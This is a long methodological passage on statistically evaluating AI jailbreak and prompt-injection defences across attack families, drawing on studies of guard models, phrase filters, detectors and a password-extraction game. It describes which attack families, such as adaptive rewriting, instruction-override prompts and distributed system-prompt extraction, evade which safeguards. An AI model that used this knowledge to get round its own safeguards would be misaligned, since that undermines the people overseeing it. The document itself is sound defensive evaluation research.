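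*A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) combined 20 studies of software that detects sentiment in text. The average accuracy was 80%, with a confidence interval of 75% to 85%, and Q was 518,042. A Q of that size mainly reflects very large test sets. The meta-analysis attributed about 71% of the variation to differences between studies and 29% to differences within them. A benchmark with several attacks in each family could similarly separate variation between families from variation within them.

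The nearest equivalent in the safety literature is the Variant Sensitivity Measure, which *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes for different versions of a single attack:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (highest rate − mean rate) / highest rate

This measure is zero when all versions do equally well and approaches 1 when only one of them works. Applied to families instead of versions, it is (80 − 23) / 80 = 0.71 for A and (35 − 22.5) / 35 = 0.36 for B, which puts them in the same order as tau. It doesn't require logarithms or the assumption of a normal curve, and zeros need special treatment only when every rate is zero.

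However, the measure does not account for noise. With few prompts per family, the highest observed rate is likely to be partly luck, so even a defence that is equally effective against every family would score above zero. The measure also does not reflect how high the rates are. If every rate for A were a tenth as high, adaptive search would succeed 8% of the time instead of 80%, and the measure would still be 0.71. The paper's purpose is to show how far an attack's published success rate can depend on the choice of version, and a ratio is suitable for that. A buyer comparing defences would also need the highest rate.

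## Explaining the differences by subgroup

Tau shows that defence A's results vary much more between attack families than B's, but it doesn't show why. If the hard families share a feature that the easy ones lack, a buyer can ask whether the attacks they expect will have it, and a developer knows what to fix. The usual features to consider are whether the attacker prepares a fixed prompt or responds to the system's replies, whether the attack takes one turn or several, which harm area it targets, and how much access to the model it needs. Subgroup analysis tests these explanations by sorting the families into groups and dividing Q among them.

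### Dividing Q between groups

The analyst first computes the mean log-odds of each group, with the same inverse-variance weights as before. If *U_g* is the total weight of group *g*, *ȳ_g* its mean, and *ȳ* the mean over all families, then for *G* groups

Q between groups = *U₁*(*ȳ₁* − *ȳ*)² + … + *U_G*(*ȳ_G* − *ȳ*)²

The rest of the total Q is variation within the groups. If there are two groups and no real differences between families, the between-group part exceeds 3.84 by chance about one time in twenty.

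In the invented table, the attacker fixes the prompts in advance in the first four families and responds to the system's replies in the last two. For defence A, the fixed families have a total weight of 18.37 and a mean log-odds of −3.52, equivalent to a success rate of 2.9%. The responsive families have a total weight of 40.75 and a mean log-odds of 0.42, equivalent to a success rate of 60%. The overall mean is −0.80, so the between-group part is 18.37 × 2.72² + 40.75 × 1.22², or about 197.

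| Part of Q | Degrees of freedom | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two groups | 1 | 196.6 | 15.9 |
| Among the four fixed families | 3 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Between the two responsive families | 1 | 24.5 | 2.4 |
| Total (parts rounded) | 5 | 227.6 | 21.8 |

The grouping accounts for most of the variation in both defences. A's four fixed families agree fairly well, since noise alone would produce a Q of 6.6 or more about 9% of the time. Its two responsive families still disagree, with rates of 45% for multi-turn escalation and 80% for adaptive search, so a buyer should see both rates rather than the combined 60%. B's families differ within each group by no more than noise would explain, so rates of about 17% for fixed prompts and 30% for responsive attackers summarise its results reasonably well.

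### Meta-regression

Meta-regression does the same job with an equation, which can also handle numerical features such as the number of turns:

*yⱼ* = *β₀* + *β₁xⱼ* + *uⱼ* + *eⱼ*

Here *yⱼ* is the log-odds of family *j*, and *xⱼ* is 1 if the attacker responds to replies and 0 if not. The coefficient *β₁* is the difference between the two groups, *uⱼ* is the remaining difference specific to family *j*, and *eⱼ* is sampling noise.

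For A, the DerSimonian–Laird method gives a remaining tau of 0.90, down from 2.28. The feature explains about 84% of the heterogeneity, measured as tau². The estimate of *β₁* is 4.12, so the odds of success are about 62 times as high for responsive attacks as for fixed ones. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio, with four degrees of freedom, runs from about 6 to more than 600.

That interval is much weaker evidence than a Q of 197, which would increase with more prompts. The regression treats the six families as a sample of fixed and responsive attacks in general, and only two of them are responsive. A common rule of thumb in medicine is to have about ten studies for each feature in the regression. Deeks and colleagues warn that most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate the causes of heterogeneity reliably, and most attack benchmarks likewise have too few attack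 families.

With so few families, other features can also look important. Suppose that only multi-turn escalation uses several turns and that only optimised suffixes require access to the model's internals. Grouping A's families by turns accounts for 15.4 units of Q, and grouping them by access accounts for 23.2. Both figures are far above 3.84, but each grouping leaves more than 200 units unexplained. Each grouping also compares a single family with all the others, so we cannot separate the effect of the feature from the effect of anything else that is different about that family.

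Adding the number of turns to the first regression would remove the remaining 24.5-unit difference between the two responsive families. The fit would look almost perfect, but only because each responsive family would have its own coefficient.

### Groups drawn around the results

An analyst can split six families into two groups in 31 ways. If they look at the rates first and choose the split with the largest between-group Q, the threshold of 3.84 is far too low. Henry Scheffé's method instead uses the threshold for the total Q, which is 11.1 for six families. This threshold is safe however the split was chosen, because no grouping can account for more than the total Q. For both defences, the between-group Q for the split by responsiveness exceeds 11.1.

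Choosing groups after seeing the results can make a mediocre defence look strong. Suppose the true attack success rate against a defence is 20% for each of 20 families, and the testers use 25 prompts per family. Each observed rate has a standard error of eight percentage points. The five lowest rates will average roughly 10% and the five highest roughly 30%, even though the defence is equally good against every family. If the developer can find a description that fits the five lowest, the defence will seem especially good against that type of attack. On new prompts, the rate for those five families would return to about 20%.

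Selective grouping can also mislead when the differences are real. A's developer could decide after the test that the product is meant for "prepared attacks" and report that 19 of 800 attempts succeeded, or 2.4%. B's rate on the same families is 17.3%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw only these two would not learn that four in five adaptive searches succeed against A.

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) provides a real example of groups made before and after the results. Wang wrote 25 prompts in each of ten categories and sorted the categories into three groups by how they evade detection. Wang then sent the prompts to a simulated email assistant behind filters of increasing strength, and counted a success whenever a prompt passed the filter. Against the strongest filter, success rates by category ranged from 12% to 76%. Applying the formulas above to these rates gives a total Q of 30.1,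 of which differences between the three planned groups account for only 1.1.

Wang also groups four categories, drawn from all three planned groups, as a "Resistant Core". These are the four categories with rates above 40%, so the label restates the result. They account for 19.6 units of Q, which is above the Scheffé threshold of 16.9 for ten categories. This confirms that the ten rates differ but doesn't explain why. To be useful, the label would need a definition that someone could apply to a new category before testing it.

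### Rules for a credible subgroup claim

Medical researchers have long experience of subgroup findings that later disappeared. Their main safeguards carry over to attack families:

1. Name the groups before seeing the results, and predict which will have the higher rate.
2. Test the difference between the groups directly.
3. Try few groupings, and report all of them.
4. Give a plausible mechanism for the difference.
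5. Repeat the comparison on new data.

People often break the second rule by testing each group separately. Suppose a new filter lowers the success rate of role-play attacks from 30 in 100 to 17 in 100, and of encoding attacks from 30 in 100 to 20 in 100. The first reduction is statistically significant (2.2 standard errors) and the second is not (1.6), but the reductions differ by only three points, with a standard error of 8.5 points. There is therefore no evidence that the filter works better on one family than on the other, let alone that it works only on role-play. Cochrane requires its reviews to test such differences formally when there are enough studies to compare subgroups meaningfully.

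Researchers do not always follow this rule. In *Exploring Treatment by Covariate Interactions Using Subgroup Analysis and Meta-Regression*, Donegan, Williams and colleagues (2015) examined how Cochrane reviews handled such features. Only 42% of the reviews had named every feature in advance. None explained how or why each feature was chosen, and none identified the features added later.

ICEMAN, a 2020 checklist by Schandelmaier and colleagues for judging subgroup claims in medicine, covers many of the same points. For meta-analyses, it adds the question of whether the comparison is within trials or between them. *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews* explains that a within-trial comparison uses patients from the same study and population. If older patients do worse in one trial than younger patients do in another, the trials may differ in much more than age. For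 attacks, the equivalent of a within-trial comparison is to test every family with the same harmful goals, judge and budget.

The first rule faces a serious objection. Higgins, a statistician who co-introduced I², and colleagues call advance specification "ill-defined" when a review covers existing studies, because the reviewers may already know the results. Benchmark designers have a similar problem because they have read the papers that introduced the attacks. However, they can run new tests, which reviewers of old trials usually cannot. They can publish their groups, then write new prompts and check whether the difference reappears.

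By these rules, the split of A's families is promising but unproven. A mechanism could explain it, since an attacker who sees replies can discard attempts that fail. The split also passes the strict test, and B's families differ in the same direction. But the idea for the split came from seeing two clusters in A's results. B also faced the same prompts as A, so its results are only partly independent evidence.

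### Harder goals and stronger attacks

Suppose two attacks each succeed on 60% of easy goals and 10% of hard ones. If one benchmark tests the first attack on 80 easy and 20 hard goals, its overall success rate is 50%. If another tests the second on 20 easy and 80 hard goals, its rate is 20%. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the choice of goals. Weighting easy and hard goals equally makes both rates 35%, but this requires results for each goal.

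Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much goals matter. They put seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B and attacked each with a search that recombines stock sentences. They used the same 100 harmful goals throughout and repeated every search three times. Their model of the results was

log-odds of success = *α_d* + *uᵢ*

where *α_d* depends on the safeguard and *uᵢ* on the goal. The goal accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, on the model's underlying scale.

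Alotaibi and Ahmed compared seven safeguards to see whether they fail on the same goals. Most of the apparent shared weakness came from some goals being easier to obtain from the model. One safeguard, a guard model (a separate classifier that screens prompts and replies), blocked nearly everything, so its results were of little use for studying shared failures. Among the 15 pairs of other safeguards, the average correlation between failures was 0.585, but two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.620. When they adjusted for how often attacks achieved each goal without a safeguard, the average for the 15 pairs fell to 0.171, a reduction of 71%.

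The 71% figure depends on the attack family and the model. It was 48% with a different attack family and 34% with Llama 2 as the model, so an analyst cannot take a published figure for the effect of goal difficulty and subtract it from another benchmark's results. Using the same goals for every family avoids the need for this adjustment.

### A classifier that one family defeats

The same study contains a clear case of a safeguard whose value depends on the attack family. The second family used a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompt. All these rates come from 300 attempts per cell:

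| Safeguard | Sentence-recombining search | Language model that rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard model cut the recombining search's success rate from 74% to 3%, but it cut the rewriting attack's only from about 22% to 19%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that most rewriting attempts failed even without a safeguard. The guard reduced the odds of success by a factor of about 90 for the recombining search and 1.2 for the rewriting attack. By contrast, the refusal prompt had no visible effect on the recombining search but cut the rewriting attack's success by two thirds.

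Goal difficulty cannot explain the difference between the attacks, because both used the same goals. For the guard model, 55 attempts succeeded only with the rewriting attack and 6 only with the recombining search. The attack budget cannot explain the rewriting attack's greater success either, because it tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the recombining search. The proposed mechanism, that the guard recognises stock jailbreak sentences but mistakes many rewritten requests for harmless ones, is plausible.

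The small reduction from 22% to 19% is less certain. Two automatic judges agreed on only 78% to 87% of a sample of replies, and the defended searches generally had an advantage because they started with prompts from the undefended search. The guard may therefore be somewhat more effective against rewriting than measured, but neither problem could hide a reduction as large as the one from 74% to 3%. The study covers only two attack families and two old open models, so it does not show that guard models are generally weak against rewriting.

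A developer who sees such a table may want to combine safeguards that cover different families, but the study shows that the combination needs its own test. The six safeguards other than the guard model should together have let through 47% of attempts, judging by the goals on which all six had failed separately. When the attacker searched against all six at once, 57% succeeded. Combining safeguards also led to more refusals of harmless requests than the separate tests implied. All seven together refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, although only 60% of those requests had been refused by at least one safeguard on its own.

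### Attacks that people choose for themselves

Benchmark designers assign the attacks, but when people choose their own, the choice can distort the comparison between families. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. The researchers collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players in five weeks. They randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three settings: a general chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot restricted to one topic. They also randomised the order of the three middle defences.

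The players picked their own techniques, and they may have used simple ones at easy levels and elaborate ones at hard levels. A simple technique could then have a high overall success rate because it faced weak defences. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each technique's success rate separately for each combination of level and model, and then averaged over the combinations with the same weights for every technique:

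adjusted rate = sum over combinations of (success rate in the combination × share of the combination)

This is the same correction as for easy and hard goals. It estimates what would happen if players in a random combination had to use a given technique.

After adjustment, attacks that tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded about 50% of the time against the summariser and 20% against the general chatbot. (The paper prints the two figures in the opposite order, but according to its text, the summariser's is higher.) Pfister and colleagues explain that a summariser should treat the player's text as material to summarise, so the attacker first has to get it to follow the text as an instruction. A general chatbot already treats the text as a request.

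The game has two advantages over most benchmarks. Every player has the same goal, so the results don't depend on how difficult different harmful requests are, and a correct password is an objective sign of success. But the analysis adjusts only for the level and the model, so if skilled players prefer certain techniques, those techniques will look stronger than they are. The techniques were also assigned by a classifier trained on only 100 to 200 labelled examples for each. The analysis used only the last prompt each player sent at each level, which either worked or was followed by the player giving up, so the rates are not the chances of success on a single try.

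### Defences matched to their tests

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tried to match each type of threat to the defence that stops it. The threat types come from a list of risks by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Maiorano sent 17 test attacks, with variations, to four simple programs that stood in for AI applications, and counted the vulnerable responses. The first program had no defences, the second had a filter that looks for known jailbreak phrases, the third had limits on use, and the fourth had the filter, the limits and two other controls.

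| Threat | No defence | Phrase filter | Limits on use | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The table is misleading, even though the counts were identical in all ten runs. It appears to show that usage limits stop jailbreaks, although the limits do not examine a prompt's content. The tests shared one connection, and the program rejected everything above five requests per second. Attacks in one category used up the allowance, so later attacks in other categories were rejected. When Maiorano sent a larger set of attacks slowly, the limits blocked none of 60. Repeating the original test could not reveal the problem because every run had the same flaw.

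The phrase filter's success was not repeated on new data either. It stopped every jailbreak in the first test, but only 4 of 20 in the larger set and 5 of 100 after a language model had reworded them. For leaks of the system prompt, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of 40 rewordings. The evidence that the first result did not repeat is strong, and a first test made of the well-known phrases the filter looks for would explain that result. The evidence that rewording reduced blocking further is weaker. The drop from 20% to 5% for jailbreaks has a *p*-value of 0.04, but that calculation treats five rewordings of the same attack as independent.

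### Publishing results by family

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, proposes that every model release include attack success rates for five families of multi-turn strategy. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in such testing. Its data on 15 proprietary models do support the idea that one average is not enough, but they also show that attack family alone does not fully explain the results.

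Averaged over the models, the five families' success rates ranged only from 20% to 30%. Within each family, the highest and lowest models' rates were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Readers therefore cannot predict a success rate well from the family unless they also know the model.

The number of turns had no consistent effect either. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate was 18% in the single-turn test and 73% in the multi-turn test, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was about 35 points lower in the multi-turn test. A regression with one coefficient for multi-turn attacks would average these opposite shifts and fit neither model. The regression needs an interaction term, which lets the effect of multi-turn attacks differ from model to model. Conley and Chang compare overall rates, not results on matched goals, so some of each shift may come from differences in what the attackers asked for.

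Success rates for each attack family are most useful when the developer also publishes the number of attempts and successes for each goal. Readers can then test the groupings that matter to them and check whether the goals were equally hard. Percentages alone might show that a model did worse against role-play than against gradual escalation, but not whether the difference was larger than noise.

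## Estimating performance on attack families outside the benchmark

Success rates by family describe only tested attacks, but a buyer also wants to know how a defence will perform against an untested family. A prediction interval gives a rough answer for one defence at a time, using one success rate per family. A multilevel model can use every attempt against every defence. Its forecasts assume that new families resemble the tested ones, which testers can partly check by withholding some of their data from the model.

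### A fixed test and the population behind it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its performance on all possible questions similar to those.

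The two quantities have different standard errors. Suppose a test makes *K* tries at each of *N* harmful goals. Let *b* be the variance of the true success rate from goal to goal, and *w* the average variance of a single try at the same goal. Then

variance for the fixed goals = *w* / (*NK*)

variance for all similar goals = *b* / *N* + *w* / (*NK*)

Suppose an attack is tried ten times on each of 100 goals and succeeds in 50% of the tries. If it always works on half of the goals and never on the rest, *w* is zero. The rate for these 100 goals is exact, but the rate for all similar goals has a standard error of five percentage points, and more tries per goal won't reduce it. If the attack works half the time on every goal, *b* is zero and both rates have a standard error of 1.6 points.

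Keller and colleagues applied these ideas to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They compared plain averages with generalised linear mixed models, a type of multilevel regression for outcomes such as right or wrong. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, both methods gave similar accuracies on GPQA-Diamond but different confidence intervals. The usual standard error was too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. It was valid for generalised accuracy, though repeated trials narrowed the interval and the mixed model narrowed it further. Some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

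The mixed model also separated *b* from *w*. AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies, but on the table task they were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions. The narrower intervals and the extra detail depend on additional assumptions, and NIST claims the gain in precision only when the mixed model is well specified.

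None of the three benchmarks tests resistance to attack, and the population in question is one of questions. A buyer who worries about new kinds of attack needs to generalise over families, which makes a much larger difference in the invented table:

| | Defence A | Defence B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family-weighted average | 23.0% | 22.5% | 0.5 points |
| Standard error for these six families | 1.2 points | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
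| Standard error for all similar families | 13.3 points | 2.9 points | 10.6 points |

The last row treats the six families as a random sample, so the standard error is the standard deviation of the six rates (or of the six differences) divided by √6. A's average precisely describes how it did on the test, but it is a very poor estimate of how A would do against attacks in general.

Adding prompts to the same families would barely make the mean more precise. On the log-odds scale, the variance of a mean over *m* families is roughly tau²/*m* plus the sampling noise, and adding prompts reduces only the noise. The standard error of A's random-effects mean is 0.94. It would be 0.93 with unlimited prompts in the same six families and 0.67 with twelve families of the present size (if tau stayed at 2.28). For B, the corresponding figures are 0.17, 0.15 and 0.12.

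### A model with defences, families and goals

A multilevel logistic model for a single attempt, in which defence *d* faces family *f* on harmful goal *g*, is

log-odds of success = *μ* + *δ_d* + *φ_f* + *γ_df* + *θ_g*

Here *μ* is the overall level and *δ_d* is how much easier than average it is to attack defence *d*. The family term *φ_f* measures how strong family *f* is against defences in general. The interaction *γ_df* measures how much stronger or weaker family *f* is against defence *d* than the other terms predict. The goal term *θ_g* measures how easily attacks achieve goal *g*. The model treats the family, interaction and goal terms as random draws from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations *σ_φ*, *σ_γ* and *σ_θ*, which are estimated from the data.

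In the invented table, adaptive search has a high *φ* because it is the strongest family against both defences. It also has a high *γ* against A because it succeeds far more often than we would expect from A's other results.

The goal term stops the analyst from counting the same goal many times. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, found that all the prompts in one published attack collection made the same underlying request. In a model with a goal term, that collection would count as evidence about one goal, however many prompts it contains. The researchers built a replacement collection with 850 different requests.

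Safety researchers have begun to fit models of this kind. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) modelled whether attacks succeeded against systems that accept both text and images. It included interactions between prompt language and attack strategy to test whether changing the language helps some strategies more than others.

### Why the interaction decides the comparison

When two defences face the same families, the family effect *φ_f* cancels from the difference in log-odds between them, because a strong family raises both log-odds by the same amount. The interaction between defence and family remains, and with *m* families it adds 2*σ_γ*²/*m* to the variance of the estimated difference, however many prompts each family has.

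Leaving out the interaction therefore makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If the analyst assumes that A and B differ by the same amount in every family, the inverse-variance method gives an odds ratio of 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.27, so the two defences look nearly equal. If the ratio can vary by family, the interval widens to 0.08 to 2.1, as in the earlier comparison. The log odds ratios in that comparison had a standard deviation of 1.98, which corresponds to a *σ_γ* of 1.98/√2, or 1.40.

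A single *σ_γ* for all defences implies that every defence is equally uneven, which is clearly untrue of A and B, whose taus are 2.28 and 0.37. The model can give each defence its own *σ_γ*, but only if there are enough families to estimate each one.

For a ranking of many defences, the interaction sets a limit on reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between defences:

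reliability = *σ_δ*² / (*σ_δ*² + *σ_γ*²/*m* + noise/(*mn*))

Here *σ_δ* is the standard deviation of the defence terms and *n* is the number of prompts per family. As *n* grows, the last term approaches zero but the middle one remains. If *σ_δ* and *σ_γ* are equal, reliability cannot exceed 50% with one family or 86% with six.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) derives ceilings of this kind for AI agents, with models in place of defences and benchmarks in place of attack families. It analyses 29,923 runs by 54 models on nine benchmarks. For ranking models within any one benchmark, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.10, and in one web-browsing test only from 0.148 to 0.153. The main obstacle to higher reliability within a benchmark was that each one used only two or three scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools.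 For ranking models across varied tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

These are projections from a fitted model, but Hardy and colleagues also checked its estimates against four benchmarks they had left out. The model's ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with those benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of scores. Three of the four comparisons used only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The ceiling itself follows from the algebra. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that it also applies to judges: if judges favour different systems, only adding more judges will reduce the resulting error.

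This supports the earlier advice to add attack families and accept fewer prompts in each, provided that each added family is easy to set up and about as informative as the others. Near-copies of an existing family are less informative.

### Partial pooling

A multilevel model does not take each family's observed rate at face value. It moves the rate towards the mean of all the families, and it moves uncertain rates further than certain ones. This is called partial pooling or shrinkage. With *yⱼ* for a family's observed log-odds, *vⱼ* for their sampling variance and *M* for the random-effects mean,

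pull = *vⱼ* / (*vⱼ* + tau²)

pooled log-odds = *yⱼ* + pull × (*M* − *yⱼ*)

A pull of 0% leaves the observed rate unchanged, and a pull of 100% replaces it with the mean. The next table shows the results of applying the formula to each defence separately, with the taus and means found earlier.

| Attack family | A observed | Pull | A pooled | B observed | Pull | B pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
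| Plain requests | 1% | 5% | 1.1% | 15% | 13% | 15.7% |
| Role-play templates | 3% | 3% | 3.1% | 18% | 20% | 18.7% |
| Encodings | 5% | 4% | 5.2% | 20% | 31% | 20.5% |
| Optimised suffixes | 4% | 5% | 4.2% | 22% | 30% | 21.9% |
| Multi-turn escalation | 45% | 1% | 44.6% | 25% | 28% | 24.0% |
| Adaptive search | 80% | 1% | 79.3% | 35% | 24% | 31.4% |

A's results differ so much between families that one family's result is little help in estimating another's, so the estimates barely change. B's results are fairly similar across families, so each one helps estimate the rest. B's estimate for encodings moves 31% of the way to the mean, but it rises by only half a point because it was already close to the mean.

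Pooling matters more when there is less data. Suppose testers try a seventh family ten times against B and succeed once. Pooling pulls the estimate 89% of the way from the observed 10% to the average across families, which gives 20%. Ten attempts are too few to show that this family is weaker than the other six. Against A, pooling would pull the estimate only 18% of the way.

The formula gives a smaller error on average, provided that nothing known in advance distinguishes the families. That condition is doubtful for B's adaptive search, whose rate the model lowers from 35% to 31.4%. Part of that correction is sensible, because the highest of six observed rates is probably partly luck. But a tester may have good reason to expect adaptive attacks to be stronger, and then it is wrong to move their rate toward a mean that includes plain requests.

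Adding the known feature to the model fixes this by pulling each family's estimate towards those of similar families. When the model separates fixed prompts from attackers who respond to replies, A's remaining tau is 0.90. A's existing estimates hardly change, but the forecast for a new family is now centred on 2.8% if it uses fixed prompts and 64% if it is responsive, instead of 10.5% for both. The 64% figure is based on two families, so it is a rough guide at best.

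### Small samples, priors and the bootstrap

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for fitting multilevel models to AI evaluations. The team, at the AI Security Institute, designed the method for costly tests, including those with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The method is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a distribution of plausible values, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get the posterior.

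The first example combines 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was right 47% of the time on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average of all the answers is close to the reasoning score, because there are about five times as many reasoning answers. The multilevel estimate is midway between the two scores, and its interval covers both. That wide interval better reflects the uncertainty about how the model would do in a third domain.

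The prior needs care when the method is applied to attack families. In this example, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its probability on a standard deviation below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The two domains had thousands of answers, enough to override this prior, but a few dozen attempts per family might not be enough. If an analyst fixed tau at 0.1 for defence A, partial pooling would raise its estimate for plain requests from 1% to 26% and lower its estimate for adaptive search from 80% to 36%. In a full Bayesian fit, A's data would raise tau, but a prior this tight would limit the increase. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis, which would reveal the problem because the simulated families would all have nearly the same rate.

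One of their decision rules is also unsafe here. They suggest calling two systems equivalent when the wider confidence interval fully contains the narrower one. A's interval of 1.8% to 42.9% contains B's of 16.5% to 28.0%, so the rule would declare the two defences equivalent, although the overlap shows only that A's mean is poorly known.

In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) offer a bootstrap, like the one in the MedGemma study, as an alternative that needs no prior. They demonstrated it on 16 image-recognition models and 19 tasks, using simulated answers that matched the published accuracies. The top two models scored 68.0% and 67.6%, and the interval for their difference included zero.

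This bootstrap redraws the questions within each task but keeps the same 19 tasks, so it measures only the uncertainty about performance on those tasks. It would give A's family-weighted average a standard error of about 1.2 points, while redrawing whole families would give about 12 points. The second estimate is crude because there are only six families, and a third of the redrawn sets would contain no adaptive search.

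Longjohn and colleagues also tried a Bayesian model on invented data in which one of two models was slightly better. The Bayesian interval detected the difference and the bootstrap interval did not. But their prior was centred on 52.5% accuracy for the better model and 50% for the other, and it carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task. If the prior had been centred on 50% for both, the estimated lead would have been about 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3, so most of the lead in this example came from the prior.

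### Hiding a dataset

An analyst can test a forecast for new families by leaving one family out, predicting its result from the rest and comparing the prediction with the observed result. B's result for adaptive search was just above the interval predicted from the other five families. For A, the corresponding interval runs from nearly 0% to 99%, so it contains the observed 80% but would have contained almost any other result too.

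The largest test of this kind concerns detectors, a common type of defence. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity, using about 105,000 prompts (47% of them malicious) from 18 datasets.

The usual method, five-fold cross-validation, splits all the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with training on every dataset except one and testing on the one left out. (Two similar datasets counted as one, so there were 17 rounds.)

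The metric was the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. Part of the fall could arise because the pooled AUC compares scores from classifiers trained on different data. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six with official test sets. Accuracy on ordinary company emails, which the classifier should let through, fell from 99.2% to 82.6%.

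Fomin's proposed explanation is that classifiers learn shortcuts. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For example, if all the emails in training are harmless, a classifier can learn to treat the email format as a sign of safety. A separate classifier could name the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so the prompts contain enough information for this shortcut. Of the 50 most influential features in one version of the detector, 28% lost at least half of their weight when one of the datasets was missing.

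The evidence that shortcuts caused the fall is weaker. Removing the 14 suspect features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap, so Fomin does not claim that the identified shortcuts explain it. The fall is well supported, and it shows that an ordinary test score poorly predicts performance on prompts from a new source.

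A new dataset is not necessarily a new attack family. Fomin also left out whole categories, which is closer to the buyer's question:

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions hidden in other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

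Leaving out the category made a large difference only for plain harmful requests. The two datasets in that category resemble each other, so each had helped the classifier recognise the other. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found a similar effect. Its detector caught nearly all examples of some jailbreak types missing from training, because closely related types remained, but it was less likely to catch more distinctive strategies. A held-out score therefore depends on how similar the remaining families are to the missing one.

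### A detector that lost almost nothing

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Their detector, AdvGuard, flags attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot. They trained it four times, each time leaving out one of four attack families. On average, it caught 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family and raised no false alarms.

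One likely reason is that the classifiers use different information. Fomin's classifiers used single prompts, whose format can reveal the dataset. AdvGuard's main classifier uses the similarity between a user's queries, usually over at least 30 related queries, and has no access to their wording. All four families produce many related queries with the same aim, so a pattern learned from three can carry over to the fourth.

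The test by Nayan and colleagues was also easier because it left out attack families but took the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same pool. Fomin's rounds also left out harmless datasets, which is where the false alarms on company emails appeared. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses a stricter design for a different detector. When it leaves out one of seven attack families, it also leaves out harmless sessions from the same machines.

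AdvGuard's other results suggest that harmless traffic affects performance. When the researchers mixed all four attack families into a varied collection of real conversations, the detector still caught 98% of attack queries but wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless ones. Harmless queries were nine times as common as attack queries, so about a quarter of the detector's alarms were false.

Four families are also very few. Even if they were a random sample, four successes out of four would be compatible with failure on as many as 53% of families, at the usual 95% confidence level. The thousands of test cases per family do not change this figure. No experiment has yet separated the effects of AdvGuard's design and its test. Rerunning the test with entire sources of harmless conversation left out would help separate them.

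### Attacks made for one defence

Leaving out known families shows how a defence handles attacks that its developer did not train on. Fomin states that this is not a test against adaptive attackers. Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard against two attacks that adjust to the system's replies, and it cut the share of exact leaks from 73–95% to at most 1%. But both attacks existed before AdvGuard, so nobody had designed them to avoid the pattern it detects. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might spread queries over several accounts, but their threat model excludes this.

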